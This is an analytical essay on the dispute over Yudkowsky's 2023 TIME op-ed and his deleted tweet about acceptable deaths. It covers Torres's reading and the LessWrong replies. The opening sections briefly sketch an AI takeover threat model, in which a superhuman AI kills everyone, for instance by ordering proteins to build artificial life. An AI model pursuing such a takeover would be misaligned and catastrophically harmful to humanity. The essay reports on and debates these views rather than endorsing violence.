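# Did Torres misread Yudkowsky's tweet about a "viable reproductive population"?

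## The TIME op-ed and the tweet in dispute

On or about 1 April 2023, someone on Twitter asked the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky replied, without giving a number, that enough people would have to survive to form a "viable reproductive population", a group large enough to sustain the human species over generations. He later deleted the answer. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), took him to be accepting the deaths of more than eight billion people. Others read remarks of this kind as a judgement that one disaster is less bad than another. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, or on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries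 to work out how to do the most good with limited means.

The deleted tweet is still discussed because, three days before posting it, Yudkowsky had published an op-ed in TIME urging governments to run some risk of nuclear war to stop the training of large AI systems. He had not said there how much loss would be too much, and the tweet appeared to give his answer. Torres has also used the tweet as evidence about a wider movement in which they regard Yudkowsky as a central figure. In their view, the movement's hopes for the distant future could excuse nearly anything in the present. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* renews the dispute over his motives in criticizing the book on superintelligence he later wrote with Nate Soares, on the ground that both men still want humanity to build such systems one day, once it can do so safely.

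Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Since 2001 he has worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. TIME published his op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), with an author note that described him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

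Torres spent roughly a decade defending longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, then publicly turned against it at the end of 2019. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they see as linked, including longtermism and effective altruism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is useful.

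### What Yudkowsky proposed

The op-ed went online on the evening of 29 March 2023. In it, Yudkowsky responded to an open letter published the same day, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought such a pause was better than none, but he did not sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

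The danger Yudkowsky was weighing a war against was AI smarter than people. AI that merely equals people concerned him less, but he thought a laboratory could cross from one to the other without noticing. He wrote in TIME that making an AI that cares about human beings is possible in principle, but that nobody yet knows how. An AI without that care need not hate people; they would simply be, in a line he quoted, "made of atoms it can use for something else". He expected humanity to lose any contest with such a system about as surely as the eleventh century would lose a war with the twenty-first. He did not think keeping the system on a computer would help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use a service like that to build artificial life.

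AI research had taken more than sixty years to get from its first proposals to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. Engineers in most fields learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He therefore held that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely outcome was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Torres reports in a 2025 paper that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95 percent.

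The prediction applies if AI is built with present methods and in the present haste. Yudkowsky allowed that people could survive building something smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new science. He gave TIME's readers much more of his conclusion than of his argument for it. Readers who find the conclusion incredible will naturally find the policy monstrous, and much of the later quarrel follows this pattern.

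Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to all large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. (He considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.) States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train the largest models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. If the United States began, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

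The two contested passages concern enforcement. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services discover a GPU cluster being built in a country that has not joined the moratorium, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In the other passage, a few lines later, Yudkowsky writes that governments should make it explicit to one another beforehand that preventing extinction by AI is "considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". They should add that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange if ..." to make large training runs less likely.

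The clause about priority ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing an all-out nuclear war, so a government that could prevent only one should prevent extinction. Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce this ranking, which makes it part of his policy and more than a remark about values. But the ranking contains no probabilities, so nobody can use it to justify a particular act without also forecasting what that act would lead to.

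In the clause about risk, Yudkowsky does recommend that states with nuclear weapons go ahead with enforcement even where it might end in a nuclear exchange. He did not say how high a risk they should accept. "Some risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in three, which are very different policies. He also did not specify the size of the exchange, since the adjective "full" appears only in the clause about priority.

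Yudkowsky had in mind airstrikes on a datacenter by states acting under an agreement. Neither passage describes anyone using a nuclear weapon first, but he did not specify in the op-ed which side would start a nuclear exchange. Two days later he added that he had meant retaliation by the country whose datacenter the allies had hit. Readers who saw the op-ed before then had to guess how the exchange would start, and some assumed he meant a nuclear attack.

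### The question and the answer

Torres places the exchange on Twitter three days after the op-ed, or 1 April. The fuller quotation is in a LessWrong comment under *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Ngo, 2023), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that was online by 3 April. One participant had described Yudkowsky as finding airstrikes that led to global nuclear war "okay if AI is slowed down". A second objected that this was "not something he said, and not something he thinks". A third then quoted the tweet as evidence. The participants mostly took Yudkowsky's fears seriously, and the third also wrote that they had seen no sign of him advocating a nuclear first strike.

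In that version the question reads, "[Y]ou've gestured at nuclear risk ... How many people are allowed to die to ..." The brackets and ellipsis show that the commenter trimmed the question too.

Yudkowsky's answer set three conditions. Enough people should survive on Earth "in close contact" to "form a viable reproductive population", there should be more of them than the minimum, "with room to spare", and they should have "a sustainable food supply". He did not explain the conditions, but they make sense for a nuclear war. Survivors scattered in isolated bands might be numerous and still fail to reproduce as one population. A large nuclear war could also ruin harvests far from any explosion, so people who lived through the bombing could starve afterwards.

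Together, the conditions mark the point at which a nuclear war would itself cause human extinction or come close to it. This fits the op-ed's ranking fairly well. If the only reason to risk a war is that extinction is worse, that reason fails once the war would also end the species, so someone who held only that ranking might well have set the limit at that point.

But Yudkowsky added a reason. So long as the conditions hold, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The op-ed does not mention space. In it he was concerned with people alive now, above all children, and he wrote about a girl called Nina who had just lost a tooth and whose mother, his partner, feared that she would not live to grow up. In the tweet he was answering a question about how many people may die, and the good he named was a distant one that nearly everyone now alive would miss. Torres's reading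 rests heavily on the tweet's closing sentence, and it is fair to say that Yudkowsky added it unprompted, since the question, as either source quotes it, did not concern space.

Yudkowsky later deleted the tweet. According to the LessWrong commenter, he worried that some people would interpret it as a call for a nuclear first strike. If so, he was worried about the means readers would think he favoured, and deleting the tweet for that reason did not withdraw what he had written about survivors. But this account is one commenter's paraphrase, and no statement about the deletion in Yudkowsky's own words has turned up. Neither has an archived copy of the tweet or the name of the person who asked the question. The commenter and Torres quote the answer in exactly the same words, which is decent evidence that the wording is right, but any text that came before the question or in the gap in the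 middle of it is still missing.

Torres quotes only the last sentence of the question Yudkowsky was answering, which asks how many people are allowed to die, and omits the words about nuclear risk without saying so. This makes the question look more general than it was, as if someone had asked Yudkowsky how many deaths he would accept to stop AGI by any means. The full question shows that he was replying to someone who had the op-ed's nuclear passages in mind and wanted to know how far they went.

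The omission hurts Torres less than it might seem to. Torres had described the op-ed and quoted its phrase about a full nuclear exchange in the paragraph just before, so an attentive reader of the essay would know that the subject was nuclear war. The missing words also hurt Yudkowsky somewhat, because they tie the question to a policy he had proposed that same week. That makes it harder to defend the tweet as a remark about values with no bearing on policy.

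### How the press read the op-ed

By then, journalists had begun to give their own accounts of what Yudkowsky wanted. The best known is VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline is closer to the text than his defenders might like, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. But VICE replaced extinction by AI with the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects that development to lead to extinction, so he might accept the headline as a conclusion, but a reader who doesn't share his forecast would think he simply prefers nuclear war to a new technology.

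The article goes further than its headline. VICE reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He had written nothing of the kind, though VICE also printed both contested passages in full, so its readers could check the summary against them. It also added a forecast he had not made, that his measures "would inevitably cause a wider war". According to VICE, an American strike on a Chinese datacenter, or the reverse, would undoubtedly start a war. Many people would find that plausible, but it turns "some risk" into a certainty and ignores the case in which the threat works and nobody builds the datacenter.

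Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reduced the proposal in April 2023 to the claim that "data centers should be bombed", omitting the international agreement and the country outside it. Weiss-Blatt accused Yudkowsky of "explicitly advocating violent solutions to AI" and quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who called the rhetoric of people like him "dangerous and unethical".

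Neither VICE nor Techdirt mentioned the tweet. Some months before Torres gave a death toll, VICE had concluded from the op-ed alone that Yudkowsky was "willing to kill potentially billions of people".

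## Torres's reading: billions of deaths accepted for a future in space

Truthdig published *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* on 23 August 2023, nearly five months after the tweet. Torres had already quoted Yudkowsky's answer in two articles that Truthdig ran on 15 and 30 June, but without a death toll. In August they worked one out, and offered it as evidence that a danger they had once thought hypothetical had become real. In steps, the argument goes like this:

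1. In TIME, Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.
2. When someone asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he named only a floor, a viable reproductive population.
3. Estimates of the smallest such population run from 150 people to 40,000.
4. About 8,054,000,000 people were alive at the time. Taking away 40,000 leaves 8,053,960,000.
5. The reason Yudkowsky gave is that the survivors would still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday".
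6. He is therefore arguing for letting more than eight billion people die for the sake of that chance.

Torres thinks Yudkowsky also assumes that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and a hostile AI would not. Yudkowsky did not state this in TIME, but his ranking makes little sense without it, and he comes close to it in the tweet. Torres is less precise about the op-ed's wording. They write that Yudkowsky would approve strikes even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange", but he used "full" only in his ranking.

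### The subtraction

The two estimates of a viable population differ widely, largely because a small group can barely survive even with luck and careful pairing, while a large one can withstand inbreeding, epidemics and bad harvests. Torres subtracts the larger figure, which is the charitable choice, but this changes the total by fewer than 40,000 people.

They leave out Yudkowsky's phrase "with room to spare", but this makes almost no difference. If ten times 40,000 people survived, 8,053,600,000 would still die. To bring the total below eight billion, 54 million people would have to survive. That is 1,350 times the higher estimate, and it is hard to read a margin that large into "room to spare".

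The conditions about close contact and food are harder to fit into Torres's sum because they don't set a number of survivors. A war that left one connected population with a steady food supply would probably leave many others alive elsewhere, so it would very likely kill fewer than eight billion people. Torres could reply that they are calculating the most deaths Yudkowsky would permit, so the minimum number of survivors is the right figure to subtract.

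But Torres doesn't keep to that purpose. Later in the Truthdig essay they write of a nuclear war "that kills more than 8 billion people", as though this were an outcome to expect. In June, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they had cited a study in which about five billion people die in a war between the United States and Russia and three billion survive. Eight billion is the most deaths that Yudkowsky's answer would permit, but Torres had better evidence for a lower estimate of a war's death toll.

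### What Torres claims about Yudkowsky

Torres concludes that Yudkowsky thinks eight billion people "should be 'allowed' to die" for the sake of a future in space. That sentence contains at least three claims about Yudkowsky, and the rest of the essay adds a claim about other people.

The most directly supported part of Torres's reading is that Yudkowsky would tolerate billions of deaths. When someone asked him for a limit, he gave a minimum number of survivors. Subtracting that minimum from the world's population gives the maximum number of deaths, so Torres needs only the tweet and a population figure to support this part of the reading.

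Torres makes a stronger claim in saying that Yudkowsky *argues* the deaths should be allowed. "Allowed" was the questioner's word. Yudkowsky neither repeated it nor objected to it, but a person who answers "how many are allowed?" by naming a limit has partly accepted the question. Torres is also inconsistent about the verb. In the passage with the arithmetic, Yudkowsky is "arguing" that the deaths should be allowed, but a few paragraphs later he "implies" it. "Implies" is much easier to defend from the tweet alone. To support "arguing", Torres has to rely on the op-ed, where Yudkowsky did recommend a policy that could end in a nuclear war.

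Torres's claim about why Yudkowsky would accept the deaths goes further still. Torres links Yudkowsky's words about the stars to "the techno-utopian vision at the heart of TESCREALism" with only an "i.e.". A hope that people will one day reach the stars is compatible with that vision, but also with much milder ones.

Finally, Torres fears that such talk could move others to violence, perhaps "some lone wolves". This could happen even if Torres has misread the tweet, since a violent reader might misread it in the same way.

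### The future that TESCREAL names

Torres infers a utopia from Yudkowsky's mention of the stars by relying on their own account of the movement they place him in. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres published in Truthdig in June 2023, explains the movement's acronym letter by letter. Transhumanism, the "backbone" of the bundle, aims to re-engineer human beings into superior "posthumans". The organised transhumanist movement was called extropianism when it began in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to advance beyond human comprehension, and cosmists expect people to merge with their machines and leave biology behind. Rationalism grew out of LessWrong, effective altruism applies similar methods to ethics, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s.

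Torres says they share the hope of a civilisation spread through space, with trillions of happy people in it, most of them digital and living in computer simulations. On this view, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that those trillions were never born, not that eight billion people died. Torres wrote that this is why Yudkowsky thought a nuclear war worth risking, since the survivors of a war could rebuild and still colonise space, while nobody could after an AI catastrophe.

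Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for Salon, had just distinguished several meanings of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something that matters, such as consciousness. An AI that killed everyone and filled the universe with paperclips would be a successor of sorts, so the extinction would be terminal and normative but not final. Torres contends that adherents of the TESCREAL ideologies care, in the end, only about the final and normative kinds, and would celebrate if conscious, happy posthumans replaced our species.

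This reading would let Torres explain why Yudkowsky asked for survivors. If the goal is to create posthumans, a breeding population of ordinary humans is worth saving because somebody has to build them. But a person who simply wanted humanity to continue would ask for the same survivors, so we can't tell from the tweet's condition about reproduction which goal Yudkowsky had.

The label "TESCREAList" doesn't explain Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a war to stop AI either, because it also covers people who want AI built quickly. In the article on the acronym, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one. Yudkowsky probably qualifies either way, as an early Extropian and the founder of LessWrong. But Torres also counts the investor Marc Andreessen, who put the word in his own Twitter profile, thinks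 developing AI is a moral obligation, and wants it built quickly. Torres is aware of the split and says the two camps share a utopia but disagree about the odds of getting there. That is a fair answer, but it means that much of the explanation for Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a war is his forecast of extinction.

### Utopian ends and utilitarian means

Torres says they became alarmed in 2018, when they still belonged to the movement and read *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, was uneasy about a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its founding figures. Bostrom reasoned that if the future could hold astronomical numbers of people, a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it may be worth more than billions of lives today.

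Häggström imagined how a politician might apply Bostrom's argument. The CIA tells the US president that a lunatic in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The agency doesn't know who or where he is. A president who accepted the argument might decide to launch a nuclear attack that kills everyone in Germany.

A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Germany has more than 80 million inhabitants, so a president who counted only the living would never give the order. But Bostrom, in the version Torres cites, allows a one percent chance that the future holds 10^52 lives, a 1 followed by 52 zeros. With those lives included, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction puts 10^44 expected lives at stake, and Germany's population is negligible by comparison.

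Torres generalises from this to utilitarian reasoning, which in their broad sense judges an act by how much good it produces overall. If a future has nearly infinite value, they argue, this reasoning implies that no finite number of deaths can outweigh even a small improvement in the odds of reaching it. They quote Häggström's worry that people could come to think "a bit of genocide or so might be a good thing", and ask what someone who reasoned this way would rule out.

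The tweet fits that pattern uncomfortably well. A person who cared only about the distant future could accept any loss except the loss of that future. Yudkowsky set his limit there and gave the future as his reason. This is arguably the best part of Torres's case, and it is stronger than the death toll, which is shocking but adds no new evidence about how Yudkowsky reasons.

Häggström's example fits less well. Torres calls it "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky proposes, and in both cases a government may kill many bystanders to stop a few people from destroying everyone. But the president kills for certain to remove a tiny risk, whereas Yudkowsky would run "some risk" of war to remove what he regards as a near certainty, above 95 percent by the figure Torres later reported. At those odds, a person could reach Yudkowsky's ranking by counting only people now alive, without including Bostrom's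 10^52 possible future lives.

Torres also cites Yudkowsky's answer to a hypothetical question about whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan centre that was studying pathogens in 2019. Yudkowsky said he was "at roughly 50%" on whether the laboratory had killed a few million people, a reference to the theory that COVID-19 leaked from it. He said he would "probably do" it "and then throw up a lot" if he could do it secretly, but that if people were going to see it, the bombing was not worth "the credibility hit on AGI". He added that he could think of better uses for a time machine.

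Torres sets this answer beside Yudkowsky's insistence that he has never called for individual terrorism, and concludes that Yudkowsky "talks out of both sides of his mouth". The answer is damaging, because he objected to an open attack on the grounds of his credibility and offered no objection of principle to a secret one. But he was weighing the lives of people alive in 2019, and he mentioned neither posthumans nor space. The answer is evidence that he would consider violent means, but hardly any evidence that his goal was utopian.

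### Who fires first, and who is listening

Torres is more careful than some other critics about what kind of strikes Yudkowsky proposes. Perkins, a user of the effective altruism forum, complained that Yudkowsky was "calling for literal nuclear strikes". Torres grants that Yudkowsky proposes only conventional first strikes and opposes nuclear ones, but asks why this matters if a nuclear war follows anyway.

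Whether the attack was a conventional airstrike or a nuclear first strike would not matter to the people killed in the resulting nuclear war, but it affects how likely that war is. A conventional airstrike leads to a nuclear exchange only if some government then decides to escalate, while a first strike already uses nuclear weapons. Torres leaves out this difference in likelihood by asking about a war that has already happened. They are right, though, that a government cannot disclaim responsibility for retaliation it foresaw and chose to risk.

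Torres's main evidence for fearing violence by individuals is the minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, held in Berkeley in late 2022. Under a heading about producing aligned AI in time, someone had suggested "be Ted Kaczynski", after the American who ran a bombing campaign. Another entry was "Strategy: We kill all AI researchers." Torres concedes that it is unclear how serious the participants were, and that Yudkowsky's institute was not directly involved, though he reportedly went to a party afterwards. Torres still holds him partly to blame, arguing that his certainty about extinction inspires such discussions.

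Torres had received threats too, including a message in October 2022 that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". Torres also quotes Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism, who wrote in 2019 that he feared for his safety. All of this predates the tweet, but it gives Torres some reason to worry about how a few people in that audience might take a remark about acceptable deaths.

### The wording of October 2025

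Torres returned to the subject on 17 October 2025, in the Truthdig article on Yudkowsky's book with Soares. In June 2023, Torres had seen no plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. In the article, they agreed that an uncontrollable superintelligence probably would, though they did not think anyone was close to building one. They called for a permanent ban but did not say how governments should enforce it.

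Torres was now making a stronger claim about motive, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct". Their main new evidence was a conversation in which Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He insisted that people don't face this choice, but his answer is much more direct evidence of his values than the tweet's phrase about the stars.

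In 2025 Torres made a weaker claim about the deaths. They described the two men as wanting superintelligence stopped even if that takes military action that "risks killing billions of people" in a thermonuclear war. Torres no longer mentioned the tweet or the subtraction. They had said in 2023 that Yudkowsky was arguing that eight billion people should be allowed to die. Their new claim, that he accepts a risk of billions dying, is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in TIME.

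## The reply: ranking two disasters is not endorsing one of them

Yudkowsky's defenders think that readings like Torres's skip a step. It takes a further argument to show that someone who judges a nuclear war less bad than human extinction would start the war or let it happen. Most of the defenders made this point in April 2023, months before Torres published the death toll, and were responding instead to readers who thought that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, or for violence in general.

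### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Within days of the op-ed, Yudkowsky replied on Twitter to readings like VICE's, which said he was threatening countries with nuclear weapons. In the scenario he described, a country that has refused to join the agreement builds a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth. The allies destroy it with conventional weapons, even if the country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in return. Any nuclear exchange would begin with that country's retaliation. He wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him, and that if he had wanted to break it, he would have said so plainly.

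Yudkowsky also wanted governments to publish the threat so that no country would set off a war by misjudging it. Suppose Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill their own populations, and Russia starts building a datacenter for one. The allies are going to attack it. If Russia doesn't know this, it may go ahead, believing its own nuclear threat will make them back down, and the two sides end up in a war that neither expected. A published threat would give Russia a strong reason not to build. Yudkowsky thought the allies should be just as explicit even if they were wrong about AI, since their belief would be enough to trigger the strike.

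Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on this kind of unclear communication. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he cites a view among historians that Hitler read Britain's polite warnings over Poland without help from his diplomats and mistook the politeness for weakness.

If this is right, a government announces that it would rather risk a nuclear war than tolerate the datacenter because it hopes the warning will prevent both. Torres's figure of eight billion deaths applies to the case where the warning fails.

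One part of the clarification goes further than the op-ed, though. In TIME, Yudkowsky had asked governments to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. In the clarification, he wrote that the allies would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed even if it were "a true and certain fact" that Russia would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons. He was describing what states with that belief would do, but he gave no sign of thinking them wrong, so it is harder to defend him by saying that he only ever accepted a risk.

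His example in 2026 is North Korea, which has perhaps fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would want diplomats to warn it to shut the datacenter down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for the country, but he would not let the risk prevent the strike. He still regards the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons as "one of the great triumphs of the post-WW2 era". He does not mention the tweet.

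Yudkowsky granted in 2023 that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that bombing a country that had not signed one would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the precedent covers the airstrike but not the risk of nuclear retaliation that made the op-ed notorious. He called his plan a last resort, and he expected that governments would not adopt it and that everyone would die.

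### Honesty about force

When critics said he was advocating violence, Yudkowsky replied that they were punishing him for candour. He said he had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Orwell thought totalitarian governments won support for brutal policies by hiding the harm behind euphemisms. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who proposes a treaty should admit that an effective one may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He invited his critics to argue that his treaty was not worth the harm it might cause.

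One can read the tweet the same way. Someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, and Yudkowsky gave an upper limit, though a more cautious writer would have avoided the question.

But in the same statement he wrote that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. He associated this view with Heinlein, and conceded that Orwell, who cared more about how many people actually died, also had a point. Still, someone who holds the Heinlein view can't disclaim responsibility for the war by saying that the threat was meant to prevent it.

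Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. He explains why in the 2026 essay, which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and which addresses the kind of lone attacker Torres fears. When a state works well, its force comes from a few known sources and people can avoid it by obeying the law. Individual violence is unpredictable, and he argues that in this case it would also be useless. If an attack ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher died, someone else would make the next discovery a few months later. He thinks only a worldwide ban could work. He says that leaders of his movement have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and that they do ask. Most of his argument is about whether violence would work, so it might not restrain someone who thought it would.

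### Ngo on comparing outcomes

Ngo offered a more general defence of people who make such comparisons, though he meant it largely as a warning to them. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Decoupling vs Contextualizing*, dates his post to 1 April 2023, around the day of the tweet. He mentions neither the tweet nor Yudkowsky.

He took his two main terms from Chris Leong, who had introduced them to LessWrong in 2018 in *Decoupling vs Contextualising Norms*, drawing on the writer John Nerst. Under decoupling norms, speakers can reasonably ask others to judge a claim apart from its implications, and a listener who keeps raising the implications looks sloppy or evasive. Contextualizing norms make it reasonable to expect speakers to address the implications, so a speaker looks sloppy or evasive for leaving them out.

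Ngo's example is the claim that, other things being equal, a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder. Philosophers who discuss axiology, the question of which outcomes are better or worse, would hear only a comparison. They would assume that the speaker still accepts a rule against murder. In a setting with contextualizing norms, people might hear some support for killing the old to save the young.

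He then supposes that the less bad of two outcomes is a war, and gives five reasons why a person might believe this and still refuse to start it:

- The person may think it wrong to start wars, whatever the consequences.
- Supporting this war could make other wars more likely, including ones the person opposes.
- People may have given them the power to start a war only because they trusted them not to.
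- Many others may think the comparison is mistaken. Ngo likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting alone but everyone loses if all sides do. If everybody went to war over their own disputed forecasts, everybody would be worse off.
- Many others may have different values, which creates the same problem even where they agree about the facts.

Torres's argument does lack a step. Yudkowsky could believe that extinction is worse than a war with few survivors and still accept limits on what anyone may do to prevent extinction. He does accept one, the taboo on nuclear first use. This limit is easy for him to accept, since he thinks a conventional missile would be enough to destroy a datacenter, but it means that he does not think the comparison justifies every measure that might help.

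Ngo's reasons are harder to reconcile with the op-ed. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition of states to act, so nobody would start a war on one person's judgement. But the country under attack would either have not accepted his forecast or have accepted it and taken the gamble. If the disagreement was sincere, Ngo's fourth reason would count against the strike. Yudkowsky did not address that reason, and he recommended being willing to strike. Ngo shows that a person can rank the two disasters without making that recommendation, but Yudkowsky had done both that week.

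The rest of *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* helps Yudkowsky even less. Ngo thought that people who discuss policy expect context partly for bad reasons, since politicians avoid isolated claims that opponents can easily attack, but he also saw good reasons. Decoupling makes it easier to build a stereotype out of true statements about unusual cases, or to force awkward hypotheticals on an opponent and then claim to be "just asking questions". So Ngo warned that people can often reasonably take a ranking of two outcomes as support for causing the less bad one, unless the speaker carefully explains that they are setting moral constraints aside. Yudkowsky's tweet included no such explanation, so by this standard Torres's reading might have been reasonable even if it was wrong about what he meant.

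Ngo conceded that people discuss international policy in a somewhat more decoupled way than domestic policy. They can advocate widely supported military action between states without breaking a taboo, but advocating violence by individuals is strongly taboo, and he urged others to keep it that way. This distinction would help defend Yudkowsky's op-ed if the intervention he proposed had wide support, but in 2023 it did not.

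*Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, a reply to Leong on LessWrong, objects that decoupling and contextualizing norms are a false dichotomy and that what matters is which parts of the context are relevant. That seems a better test for the tweet. The op-ed is clearly relevant to it, while a utopia of digital people, which neither Yudkowsky nor the questioner had mentioned, is much less so.

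### The argument in the comments

Several of Ngo's readers immediately applied his post to Yudkowsky. One argued that many people can't keep two claims and the relation between them in mind, so when they read "X would imply Y", they think the speaker asserted both X and Y. This commenter thought that a reader who already understood deterrence would follow Yudkowsky's sentence about a nuclear exchange, while others would replace it with something crazy that he had not said.

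Another participant answered that Yudkowsky could have prevented this, since anyone who spent five minutes looking for the sentences most open to misreading would have found the ones about nuclear exchanges. Another reply pointed out that the disputed sentence doesn't mention deterrence. Defenders who find it there are supplying context, just as the critics are, and the sentence read strictly on its own gives only a risk of unspecified size. That is a fair objection to anyone who asks critics to stick to the words but then uses a theory of deterrence to explain them.

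The commenter who denied that Yudkowsky thought a global nuclear war acceptable relied on such a theory. Nuclear states draw red lines around many things, most of them much less bad than a nuclear war, and the commenter took Yudkowsky to be saying that AI is bad enough to deserve a red line too.

David Schneider-Joseph then quoted the tweet and thought it fair to conclude that Yudkowsky "would trade nuclear devastation for preventing AGI". He says elsewhere on LessWrong that he works full-time on existential risk from AI, so he was not hostile to the cause.

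A defender replied that most nuclear powers would accept devastation to prevent the other side's victory. A government that cared only about the number of human survivors should not fire back at incoming missiles, because that would only add to the dead. Governments commit to firing back so that nobody launches in the first place. The defender called this policy hardly less insane than Yudkowsky's proposal, but thought it made sense as a way of keeping the peace. A commenter on the EA Forum post *That Alien Message The Animation* made a similar case against the charge that Yudkowsky was willing to cause a nuclear war. The commenter imagined a country doing something that others believe more threatening than nuclear war, and refusing to negotiate.

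Schneider-Joseph answered that committing to a terrible act to make a threat credible is different from preferring the act's result, and that Yudkowsky's tweet seemed to express a preference. This is a strong reply. A general may promise to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be pointless once the missiles have landed. Yudkowsky, however, named the losses he could accept and gave the chance of reaching the stars as his reason.

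The defender replied that a threat loses its force if the person making it admits they would rather back down, so someone who wants it to work has to sound as if they prefer the war. Schneider-Joseph said that governments would be making this threat, so Yudkowsky's own credibility hardly mattered, and that he didn't think Yudkowsky was holding back his real views. A bluff would also be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's insistence on being frank.

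Another commenter defended the preference itself, arguing that both outcomes are terrible but one is much worse. A nuclear war that leaves some people alive, though it kills most, is presumably better than one outcome Yudkowsky fears, in which an AI with worthless goals builds nanotechnology that consumes all life on Earth. Schneider-Joseph did not dispute the comparison, but objected that nobody had justified the certainty that AGI would lead to the second outcome. He argued that predictions about future technology have a poor record, and that Yudkowsky's institute had not published a formal account of why it was so confident.

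Another participant said certainty was unnecessary, because the choice is between a risk of extinction and a risk of nuclear war. That is true of the policy, but Schneider-Joseph replied that in the tweet Yudkowsky had accepted the devastation itself, so the main remaining uncertainty was what AGI would do.

By the end, the two sides were closer than they had sounded, and were arguing about how likely AGI was to kill everything. One critic agreed that nuclear devastation would be preferable for anyone certain of this, but found such certainty "a bit scandalous". A defender thought that certainty reasonable if companies were building AGI recklessly, and compared them to a person juggling vials of smallpox in a crowded square.

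When another commenter said that billions of deaths were the only realistic outcome of Yudkowsky's proposal, Schneider-Joseph disagreed. He wrote that the proposal might simply succeed in stopping large training runs, but that Yudkowsky was "too willing to risk billions dead to achieve that". He had reached this view from the same tweet months before Torres did the subtraction, and it doesn't depend on any claim about utopia.

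### Answering every hypothetical

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares most of Yudkowsky's fears about AI but not his confidence, published a long defence of the op-ed that April. He emphatically denied that Yudkowsky had called for any use of nuclear weapons. Given what Yudkowsky believes about AI, Mowshowitz thought the op-ed's plan was "the only known sane proposal".

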